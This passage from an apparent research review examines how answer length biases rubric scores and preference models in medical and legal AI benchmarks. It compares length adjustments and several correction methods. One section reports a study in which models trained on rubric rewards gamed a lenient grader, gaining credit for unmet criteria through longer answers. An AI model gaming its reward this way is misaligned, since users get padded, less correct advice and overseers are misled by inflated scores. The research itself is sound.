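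The researchers attribute the 1.1-point rise in MDIA's score to a smaller length deduction, and they compare the score with OpenAI's adjusted figure for GPT-5.4, 48.1. At HealthBench Professional's rate, cutting 1,594 characters reduces the deduction by 4.7 points. If MDIA's scores include the same adjustment, the unadjusted score therefore fell by about 3.6 points. The shorter answers would then have met fewer of the physicians' criteria, despite the instruction to keep the clinical content.

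With a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's main results show the score falling from 67.7 to 65.9, but a footnote reverses the two numbers. The other details in the paper support the fall. All these changes are small compared with the estimated standard error of about 2.3 points, so the experiment can't show whether the system removed only filler.

### Medical models before and after adjustment

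Medical training often makes answers longer, so adjusting scores for length can decide whether the training seems to have worked. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their six medical models, discussed earlier, on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B as the grader, and all six scored higher than the general models they came from. Most of the gain was in completeness. In four of the models, completeness rose by 19 to 32 points, while accuracy rose by only 4 to 7. Scores for communication quality fell in four of the six. We would expect this pattern if longer answers met more criteria but were less pleasant to read.

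The researchers then deducted 1.47 points per 500 characters, which is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's rate for the full HealthBench is 2.99, and the last column of the table applies it to the researchers' published lengths and gains.

| Medical model trained from | Added length (characters) | Gain, unadjusted | Gain at 1.47 | Gain at 2.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
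| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −10.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −3.7 |

The conclusion about medical training depends almost entirely on which deduction rate the researchers use. Four of the six models still improve at the lower rate, but only OLMo-2-32B improves clearly at the higher one, and the ten-point gain for Apertus-70B disappears.

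Both rates may not apply to these results, because OpenAI estimated them from its own models and grading system, and graders differ a good deal. When Gemma-4-31B graded gpt-oss-120b, the scores were 6.9 points higher on HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard than OpenAI had reported. A more lenient grader might also give more credit for each extra sentence, so that 500 characters would add more points.

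KMed-31B, a medical model from NAVER, shows an even larger effect. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* emphasises the unadjusted scores, which rank the model first on HealthBench Hard. The adjusted scores, in an appendix, rank it third of the four models compared. The table shows the versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
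|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |

KMed-31B's answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deducting points for length shrinks KMed-31B's lead over Gemma-4-31B, the model it came from, from 18.9 to 6.8 points on Hard but only from 12.3 to 8.9 on Professional. The training therefore still helped, though by much less than the unadjusted scores suggest. The deduction also moves GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 into first place on Professional.

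Adding useful content can raise scores even after adjusting for length. NAVER's team wrote a prompt that told models to point out missing information and check whether the question was based on a mistake. On HealthBench Professional, the prompt raised the scores of all four models they tried, both with and without the length adjustment.

The same model can look better or worse depending on whether a benchmark penalizes length or requires a minimum of coverage. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of tests for medical AI, reports the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them, which could disadvantage short answers.

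### Has any physician judged the adjusted ranking?

Physicians have checked much of the grading, but apparently not the length adjustment. In Med Evidence Bench, three physicians reviewed 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The automatic grader matched their majority verdict slightly better than individual physicians matched one another (F1 scores of 0.930 and 0.904). Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves on the HealthBench consensus criteria (0.698 against 0.672). These checks support the decisions about individual criteria but don't show whether an answer that meets eight criteria in 4,000 characters is better than one that meets seven in 2,000.

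The nearest evidence comes from the LLM judge that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues validated against clinicians' pairwise choices. Their medical version of Gemma-3-27B scored 1.4 points above Google's MedGemma-27B on HealthBench before adjustment for length and 2.2 points below it afterwards, even at the lower adjustment rate. When three LLM judges voted on answers to other clinical questions, the Gemma version, which gave longer answers, beat MedGemma 57.1% of the time. This only weakly supports the unadjusted ranking, because one of the three judges found no clear difference and the two judges checked for length bias slightly favoured longer answers.

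The judge's results for answers of similar length, described in the previous section, are more informative. The judge clearly favoured the medical version of Apertus-70B, whereas at the 2.99 rate that version scores almost the same as the original on HealthBench. For EuroLLM-22B, the judge leaned towards the original, which also scores higher at both rates. The lower rate gives the same winner as the judge for four of the five models it compared this way, and the higher rate for only two. This suggests that 2.99 is too high for these models, but the samples are small, the questions differ, and the judge isn't a physician.

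Physicians could test this simply and directly by comparing answers from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 to the same HealthBench conversations without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.1 leads by 8.5 points before adjustment and trails by 3.1 afterwards. If physicians mostly preferred GPT-5.1's answers, the adjustment would be too strong, at least for their purposes. The result might depend on who takes part, given the earlier finding that surgeons and family doctors want different amounts of detail.

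Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite OpenAI's result of 43.7 for physicians' own answers to HealthBench Professional, below GPT-5.4's 48.1. A rubric may list more than a physician would normally write in reply to a colleague. If so, a model that covers the whole list includes points that physicians ask for in rubrics but leave out of their own answers, perhaps because they lack the time or think a shorter answer is enough.

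### When the rubric becomes the reward

When rubrics are used for training rather than just evaluation, they can change how a model answers. KMed-31B was partly trained this way to answer clinical questions. In the last stage of this training, another language model wrote criteria with positive weights only, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. The reward did not penalize length. NAVER's team notes that the training didn't explicitly limit length, and names shorter answers as a goal for future work.

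In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied how such training affects answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check answers against the criteria. Three stronger models from different companies also checked the same answers during training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply during training, but the scores that three stronger models gave the same answers rose much less. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, all three stronger models marked 39% as unmet early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores rose and then fell back when GPT-4o-mini was the grader, but kept rising with GPT-OSS-120B.

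The graders' mistakes can still bias rubric scores toward longer answers. In a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another fifth, the answer covered the right topic without making the necessary point. A long answer that touches on many topics could earn credit this way without including the facts the physicians wanted.

Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. Strong LLM judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that require an answer to include something, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that these inclusion criteria were correlated with longer answers containing more claims, though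 this doesn't prove that the criteria caused the change.

The distinction between presence and absence criteria helps to explain this result. An answer can meet a presence criterion, such as "Warns about stomach ulcers", by adding a sentence. Even an empty answer meets an absence criterion, such as "Does not recommend naproxen as well", and more text can only violate it. If a rubric consists mostly of presence criteria, adding text is usually the easiest way to raise the reward. Each new claim may also be wrong, but the answer loses points only for mistakes the rubric lists.

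The judges without the rubric were also language models, so their preference for the original answers doesn't prove that physicians would agree. Those judges may have undervalued needed detail, just as the judges with the rubric may have undervalued brevity. Two possible remedies are to add criteria against irrelevant or unsupported claims and to use the length-adjusted score as the reward. Under the second remedy, at OpenAI's rate for HealthBench, an extra 100 characters would raise a model's expected reward only if they added more than 0.6 points to its expected score before the adjustment. That would discourage guesswork, but also any useful advice that the physicians had left out of the rubric.

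## What do expert-checked legal comparisons show?

The answers that people with legal training prefer in paired comparisons tend to be longer, but it is unclear how much of the extra length is needed content. In the most direct test, attorneys stopped favouring the better answer when the weaker one was longer, though the added length may have included useful analysis. Preference models whose developers tried to remove a bias towards long answers match legal annotators' choices fairly often, but less often than the strongest general language models do. No published study appears to have compared a preference model's choices with lawyers' choices before and after a length correction.

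### Building 1,331 legal pairs

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests preference models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. There are 41 kinds of task, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers and, except in the drafting tasks, had to give their reasoning before a final answer.

Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics from the reference answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the rubrics to score most answers from 0 to 100. The researchers scored the rest with simple rules. For example, a predicted prison sentence lost one point for each month it differed from the reference sentence. The researchers then paired answers with clearly different scores, where the higher-scoring answer was in the top half. An annotator compared the two answers, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if the annotator agreed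 with the automatic scores.

Five master's students in law did this checking, which took 560 hours. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people gave the same verdict 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% without ties. People agreed with the automatic scores about as often (79.9%, or 86.1% without ties). Two people agreed least often on analysis tasks (64.7%) and most often on drafting tasks (96.2%). However, annotators of the drafting tasks could read the automatic scorer's reasons, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

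The checking removes bad labels but can also hide a length bias. If Gemini preferred a long answer and the student preferred the short one, the researchers dropped the pair instead of reversing its label. The benchmark may therefore have too few pairs in which the short answer was better.

### Where the preferred answers are longer

The average lengths vary widely between kinds of task. The paper doesn't give the unit of length, so the last column is the most useful.

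| Kind of task | Pairs | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 449.9 | 435.9 | +3% |
| Understanding | 228 | 670.5 | 566.9 | +18% |
| Analysis | 377 | 661.7 | 446.2 | +48% |
| Decision | 296 | 648.4 | 345.5 | +88% |
| Writing | 124 | 995.0 | 874.7 | +14% |
| All | 1,331 | 642.6 | 482.0 | +33% |

How much content a task requires could explain much of this pattern. A knowledge question often has a fixed answer, so extra words don't help. One example asks for the text of an article of China's Family Education Promotion Law. The preferred answer gives it in a sentence, while the rejected one recites much longer text that isn't in the article. An analysis task may need a longer answer because it has to discuss each disputed fact.

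The gap is widest for decision tasks, where the explanation works less well. In 137 of the 296 pairs, the task was to predict a prison sentence, and answers were scored only on the number of months, so extra explanation couldn't earn points. In one example, the reference sentence was 16 months, the preferred answer was 18 and the rejected one was 30. If the preferred answers to these questions are also longer, it is probably because better predictions came with longer reasoning, or because annotators followed their instructions to penalise answers without any reasoning. But the researchers don't report lengths for each task, so most of the gap could come from the other 159 pairs, which include tasks such as planning legal work.

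The choice of models may also contribute, since strong commercial models wrote more of the preferred answers and medium-sized models wrote more of the rejected ones. As in general preference data, stronger models may write answers that are both better and longer. Gemini may also have scored long answers too highly when it applied the rubrics. Average lengths can't distinguish between these explanations.

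At least some of the labels clearly favor content over length. In another example, a company has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan, and the question is what the authority should do. The preferred final answer says that the authority can add 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the original fine. The rejected one is longer and sets out three tidy steps, but it omits the percentage a lawyer would need and says only that the daily addition is usually limited to some proportion of the fine.

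### Preference models compared with general judges

Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as an LLM judge, chose the preferred answer in 86.9% of pairs, the best result on the benchmark. Skywork Qwen 8B, the best of the preference models that output a numerical score, did so in 78.1%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that general language models mostly outperform models trained to judge answers, probably because the latter learned from few legal comparisons.

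The results look different when three preference models are compared with general models of the same family and size, as in the next table. Each figure is the preference model's accuracy minus the general model's, in percentage points. The preference models' developers had curated the training data against verbosity, and Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised wordy correct solutions in mathematics.

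| Kind of task | Skywork Qwen 8B vs Qwen3 8B | Skywork Llama 8B vs Llama 3.1 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B vs Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.7 | 0.0 | −7.8 |
| Understanding | +1.8 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Analysis | +4.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 |
| Decision | +2.9 | +6.9 | +4.9 |
| Writing | +2.0 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| All | +2.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

All three preference models do slightly better overall than their general counterparts, so Claude's large lead over them probably reflects its general ability more than their preference training. Their advantage over the general models is largest on analysis and decision tasks, where the preferred answers are much longer than the rejected ones. If the preference models penalised long legal answers as heavily as long mathematics solutions, we would expect their advantage to be smallest on these tasks.

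They may be good at judging legal reasoning, or they may still score ordinary longer answers higher, as they did on RewardBench 2, and gain where longer answers usually win. The general models were also told not to let length affect their verdicts, which may have lost them some easy points. Each kind of task has only a few hundred pairs, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

None of these comparisons tests a preference model before and after a length correction. The preference models differ from the general ones in their training, their instructions and how they give a verdict, so we can't attribute any difference in accuracy to the curated data. A proper test would compare two versions of the same preference model, with and without the correction, and report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer was better and pairs where the shorter one was. Huang, Zhou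 and colleagues don't split their results this way. They also don't report how often the longer answer was better, so we don't know how accurate it would be to always choose the longer one.

They tested whether accuracy on the benchmark carries over to best-of-N selection. Ten judges and preference models each picked the best of four answers that a small Qwen model gave to questions from two other legal benchmarks. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the picks was 0.98. Selection raised the average score only slightly, from 51.0 to 52.4 with Skywork Qwen 8B and to 54.3 with Claude Opus 4.5. The test used only 50 questions from each of the two benchmarks, one of which had also supplied the questions for 182 of the original pairs.

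Training on legal data didn't improve Qwen3 8B's score. The researchers trained it as a preference model on about 39,000 legal pairs labelled with GPT-5.2, and it scored 73.0%, compared with 75.7% for the same model with only a prompt. Showing the reference answer to a model acting as judge helped more, raising Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8%.

### A second benchmark with the same name

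*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is also called LegalRewardBench. It covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and language models supplied all the preference labels. The benchmark tests whether a preference model can recognise an answer that retrieved legal passages support, and whether the model prefers a refusal when the passages don't contain the answer.

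The researchers took 100 expert-written questions and put each one with six different sets of passages. Three sets included the passage that answers the question and three didn't. Four language models answered every version, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers. The preference order depends on the passages:

- **The passages contain the answer.** An attempt beats a refusal. Between two attempts, the one with better support from the passages wins. If they are equal on that, a correct answer beats an incorrect one, and then a complete answer beats an incomplete one.
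- **The passages don't contain the answer.** A refusal beats any attempt, even one that happens to be right.

When three other language models supplied the labels, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't replace a check by legal experts.

They do report lengths, in tokens, for the 1,220 pairs.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
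|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt beats a refusal | 610 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| A refusal beats an attempt | 347 | 11.9 | 104.3 |
| One attempt beats another | 263 | 76.6 | 78.4 |

Over all pairs, the preferred answers average about 67 tokens and the rejected ones about 52. This gap combines two very large differences in opposite directions, rather than reflecting a mild general preference for longer answers. When both responses attempt an answer, their lengths hardly differ. Completeness decided only 38 pairs, so this benchmark provides little evidence about needed content.

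The way Franzone and colleagues score answers can add a length bias of its own. Most of their models have no final layer that produces a score, so they use the probability that the language model gives to the answer:

total score = sum of log(probability of each token)

Each token's log-probability is negative, so every extra token lowers the total. Suppose a refusal has 11 tokens with an average of −1, and an answer has 94 tokens with an average of −0.5. The totals are −11 and −47, so the refusal scores higher, although the answer's tokens are more likely on average. Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the result. The researchers use this average for their legal test, but they train with direct preference optimisation, which uses the totals.

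They also tried to balance answer lengths in the data by having Ministral 8B expand the preferred refusals to two or three sentences. Where the rejected answer was a needless refusal, the model replaced it with an invented answer of similar length. A version of Ministral trained on general and legal pairs scored 66.0% without the balancing and 84.9% with it.

This improvement probably overstates the benefit. The researchers rewrote the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so the trained model could have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites. Replacing a needless refusal with an invented answer also changes what the pair tests. The balancing made no clear difference on a general benchmark with no rewritten pairs, where Ministral scored 73.7% after training without it and 72.7% with it.

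The trained model was still poor at recognising complete answers. On the general benchmark's question-answering pairs, it chose the more complete answer only 50% of the time but the more concise one 96% of the time. Franzone and colleagues reviewed 40 of its mistakes and found that 55% involved completeness, typically a preference for a short answer that gave the conclusion without the exceptions and qualifications. A model with this fault would be a poor judge of legal advice. The problem existed before the balancing, since untrained Ministral chose the more complete answer only 28% of the time.

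### Attorneys and reversed lengths

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how length affects lawyers' own choices. They recruited 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience and used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as revising an indemnification clause for a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each task from prompts that asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities.

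In 1,530 comparisons, the attorneys chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The choices alone therefore couldn't show whether the attorneys were rewarding quality or length.

The researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the rewrite was 1,400. Twelve attorneys then repeated 300 of their comparisons using the rewritten answers. The excellent answer's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

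Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original advantage into two parts, where L is the part that goes with length and Q is everything else:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length. With only twelve attorneys, the estimate is imprecise (95% interval roughly 44% to 94%). The model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

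As Yang and colleagues point out, a language model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may well add useful analysis, not just padding. So the result shows that these attorneys often preferred a longer answer from a lower level, but not whether they were wrong to do so. They also didn't seem to give a fixed amount of credit for each extra word. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

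Attorneys from the same group also scored answers with expert-written rubrics. The higher-level answer, which was nearly always the longer one, scored higher only 54.2% of the time. On about three quarters of the criteria, the two answers received the same points. Most of the extra length therefore added nothing to the rubric scores, whereas on HealthBench added length clearly raised scores.

One explanation is that the attorneys' direct choices rewarded length or polish. Another is that the rubrics missed nuances the attorneys noticed. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the prompts changed every aspect of quality together. Real answers differ more in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better at detecting that.

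### Length and lawyers' grading

The link between length and rubric results is stronger in other legal benchmarks. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 413 research questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations are valid. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of 341 decisions about individual criteria.

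Models with longer average answers tended to have higher pass rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 passed on 40.0% of questions with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 38.5% with about 2,320. The attorneys' own reference answers averaged 536 words. After reading answers to a small public sample of questions, Drozdov and colleagues concluded that the extra text was mostly headings, background and discussion of uncontested points. An experienced lawyer wouldn't need some of that, though a client might need the background.

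*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a much stronger correlation between answer length and an automatic measure of correctness across models than across individual answers. The correlation was 0.78 when comparing the average answer lengths of 15 models, but only 0.21 across 11,055 individual answers. Legal experts made 323 blind judgements to check an LLM judge, so these judgements don't show how the experts themselves responded to length.

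Human graders can also reward length. Nagl reports that marks in law exams rise with length and considers this a fault because length isn't part of legal skill. This criticism is too strict if students who write more also discuss more of the issues. Nagl proposes testing automatic graders with padded answers and answers that lack a decisive reason, in tests much like Soumik's.

Covering more points doesn't guarantee a good mark from lawyers, either. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model wrote three judgments for a professional exam. An LLM grading with the official criteria gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examining committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

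### The missing test on lawyers' labels

Each of these studies has part of what a direct test would need. Huang, Zhou and colleagues have preference models and human-checked legal labels, but they didn't apply a length correction. Franzone and colleagues changed the lengths in their training data but didn't have lawyers judge the results. Yang and colleagues have attorneys' choices before and after a change in length, but they didn't test a trained preference model. They suggest training one model on the attorneys' choices and another on their rubric scores, which would show whether models learn different length preferences from the two kinds of judgement.

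Their data would also suit a test of existing corrections. The original pairs aren't enough, because the higher-level answer is almost always longer, so a word count alone would usually identify it. The 300 reversed comparisons add cases where it isn't longer. Attorneys chose the longer answer in 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and 56.3% afterwards, so a model that ignored length would probably disagree with them fairly often. To decide whether the model or the attorneys' choices were at fault, lawyers would have to read the longer versions and mark which additions a client would need.

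## Can a correction depend on what the question needs?

Several recent methods adjust how they correct for length according to the question or the quality of the answer. In their developers' tests, these methods preserve more accuracy or quality than corrections that treat all length alike. But the tests use general tasks and rely on ordinary people's choices or automatic judges, and none uses labels from clinicians or lawyers. The methods alone also can't show whether the extra words in an answer are needed. Another approach is to collect preferences within the specialist field, although the psychotherapy dataset described below was never checked for length bias.

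### Two questions, one deduction

A patient who asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" needs a dose and several warnings. A short answer is enough for a client who asks how long she has to appeal a judgment in a US federal civil case. She usually has 30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party.

Suppose a preference model gives one point for each needed item, and its length bias adds half a point per 100 words. A uniform correction subtracts two points per 100 words from every answer, a rate fitted to general data in which longer answers had more content too. OpenAI's adjustment on HealthBench also applies one rate to every conversation. A query-dependent correction makes the full deduction on the appeal question, where longer answers rarely win, and none on the ibuprofen question, where they usually do.

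| Answer | Words | Needed items | Uncorrected | Uniform | Query-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen: dose, ulcer warning | 60 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Ibuprofen: dose, ulcer and pregnancy warnings | 160 | 3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Ibuprofen: dose, ulcer warning, padding | 160 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| Appeal: both deadlines | 20 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Appeal: both deadlines, padding | 220 | 2 | 3.1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

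The uniform correction ranks the right answer about the appeal higher, but it also ranks the ibuprofen answer that omits the pregnancy warning above the one that includes it. The query-dependent correction ranks the right answer higher on both questions. However, it still scores the padded ibuprofen answer above the shorter one with the same content, because it leaves that question uncorrected and the length bias remains. If the correction had learned only that medical and legal questions need long answers, it would leave both questions uncorrected, and the padded answer about the appeal would score one point higher than the right one.

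A uniform deduction of half a point per 100 words would have been right for both questions, but as explained earlier, nobody can find that number from scores and lengths. Adapting the deduction to the question can limit the damage when the deduction is too large.

### Adding length back for some questions

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections lose accuracy because they suppress length equally for all questions. They say people tend to want detail when they ask for an explanation "like I'm five", but want a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

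Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), starts with ODIN's two final layers, one for quality and one for length. But ODIN throws the length score away after training, whereas ALBM adds a third layer that reads only the question and decides how much of the length score to put back:

final score = quality score + w(question) × length score

Training fits the weight w using the ordinary preference loss on the final score, without labels for how much detail each question needs. The weight therefore grows for the kinds of question where people tended to choose the longer answer.

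In their main test, on WebGPT, Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with balancing the pairs by length.

| Preference model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 |
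| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

Both uniform corrections lowered overall accuracy here, and they did so again with two other starting models and on two other datasets, by between 0.1 and 6.5 points. This is fairly consistent evidence that uniform corrections make a model worse at predicting which answer people chose, but weaker evidence that they make it worse at judging which answer is better. The table implies that people chose the longer answer in about 60% of the WebGPT pairs, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from favouring longer answers rather than from judging quality.

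ALBM beat both uniform corrections in all five settings but did worse than the uncorrected model in three, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On WebGPT, it raised the error rate from 19% to 30% where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call this loss minimal. It is smaller than the loss from ODIN, but it would matter in a field where the longer answer is usually better.

The names of the test groups can also mislead. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the chosen answer was longer and "length-neutral" if it was shorter, regardless of the question. The same question could appear in pairs of both kinds, so good results on both groups don't show that the third layer identifies which questions need detail.

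A separate test by Bu and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They took pairs of answers from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy differed between the two versions. ALBM's difference varied between forums and followed the correlation between length and human votes more closely than ODIN's did. But forum users, not lawyers, voted on the legal answers, and they may have rewarded long, confident answers that a lawyer would reject. The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, so a model that penalises length can get the same value as one that rewards it.

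The last test used the scores in reinforcement learning. Policy models trained with ALBM's scores wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected scores, 206 for ODIN and 125 for balanced pairs. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM answers in 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones, and the uncorrected answers in 28%. For ODIN, the figures were 28% and 31%, and for balanced pairs 25% and 45%. Among the three corrections, longer answers did better, so a bias toward length in GPT-4o could explain part of their ranking, but not why ALBM beat the uncorrected scores, which produced longer answers.

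No clinician or lawyer labelled any of these pairs. If ALBM learned from the clinicians' choices described earlier, where the winning answers were usually longer, the weight would probably rise for everything that looks medical. The length score would then credit any long medical answer, because it depends on the number of tokens, not warnings. A question about whether two brand names refer to the same drug would be treated like a question about chest pain, unless the data contained enough brief medical questions for the third layer to tell them apart.

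### Learning from length instructions

A correction can depend on the question only if the preference model uses the question, and it may not. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary preference models on OpenAssistant conversations, then replaced every test question with the words "empty prompt" or with a random question. Accuracy barely changed. For example, a small Qwen model scored 63.9% with the real questions, 64.1% with the empty ones and 64.4% with the random ones. Across all six models, at least 85% of individual choices stayed the same.

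Cai and colleagues' remedy is to turn the comparison around. An ordinary pair has one question and two answers, but their new pairs have one answer and two versions of the question, only one of which includes a length limit. They build two new pairs from each original one:

- **From the chosen answer.** They add a limit that the answer breaks. If the answer has 150 words, the limit might be "100 words or less". The answer should score higher with the original question than with the limited one.
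- **From the rejected answer.** They add a limit that the answer keeps. If the answer has 80 words, the same limit would do. The answer should score higher with the limited question than with the original one.

Some of the limits set a minimum length instead of a maximum. The method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two versions of the question, which gives the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model. Its loss is

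loss = −log σ(r(question, chosen) − r(question with broken limit, chosen)) − λ × log σ(r(question with kept limit, rejected) − r(question, rejected))

where r is the score and λ balances the two kinds of pair. Training uses these pairs together with the original ones.

Both kinds of pair are necessary. When Cai and colleagues left out the pairs from rejected answers, the model learned to mark an answer down whenever the question included a length limit, even if the answer kept to it. An earlier approach added the limit to an ordinary pair and labelled the answer that met it as the winner. This taught models to follow limits but made them worse at judging content.

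It is not obvious why the new pairs should reduce length bias. If a model adds 0.01 points per word to every answer, that bonus is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels out, so training on these pairs does not directly reduce it. Cai and colleagues hypothesise that a model that has learned to recognise length as a requirement stops treating it as a sign of quality. Their evidence for this is the test results.

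For the main test, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair twice, so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other while its meaning stayed similar. A rule based only on length would score 50%. These are the results for the three models that could already follow instructions:

| Starting model | Ordinary preference model | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
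| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The lead over ODIN is large, and was similar or larger for the three models without instruction training. When GPT-4o rewrote the same answer at three lengths, the new model's scores stayed the most stable. As with other rewriting tests, this result depends on GPT-4o having kept the content intact.

The methods ranked in the same order when used to train policy models. Cai and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning and compared its answers with those of a starting model on everyday instructions. It won 40% of the time with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter preference model, 45% with ODIN and 49% with the new method. The average answer length fell from 597 with the ordinary model to 336 with ODIN and 277 with the new method. The gain was clearer with direct preference optimisation, where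 Llama 3.1 8B won 64% of the time with the new pairs and 43% with Park and colleagues' length term.

The method responds to length instructions in the question, so it covers one case that Zhao and colleagues raise, in which users explicitly ask for a longer and more detailed answer. The patient's question about ibuprofen has no such instruction. For questions like this, the method is designed to give scores that don't change with length, much as a uniform correction does. Whether it still scores an answer higher for including the pregnancy warning depends on what it learned from the original pairs. Cai and colleagues used no medical or legal experts, so this remains untested. A hospital could add "in 150 words or more" to every question, but a padded answer would meet that minimum as easily as a complete one.

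### Quality sets the sign, length the size

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, change how reinforcement learning uses the preference model's scores, without changing the model itself. Their method, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS), applies to algorithms in which the policy model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in their experiments. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

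A length penalty can change the sign of an advantage. The table shows an invented group of four answers to the ibuprofen question, with a penalty of 0.1 points per 100 words.

| Answer | Words | Score | Advantage | With the penalty | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four needed items | 200 | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| No pregnancy warning | 120 | 0.78 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Dose and ulcer warning | 60 | 0.74 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
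| Dose and padding | 60 | 0.68 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

With the penalty, training would discourage the complete answer and encourage one that omits two needed items. QGLAS prevents this by computing the advantages from quality alone and only then adding a bonus:

new advantage = quality advantage + λ × h

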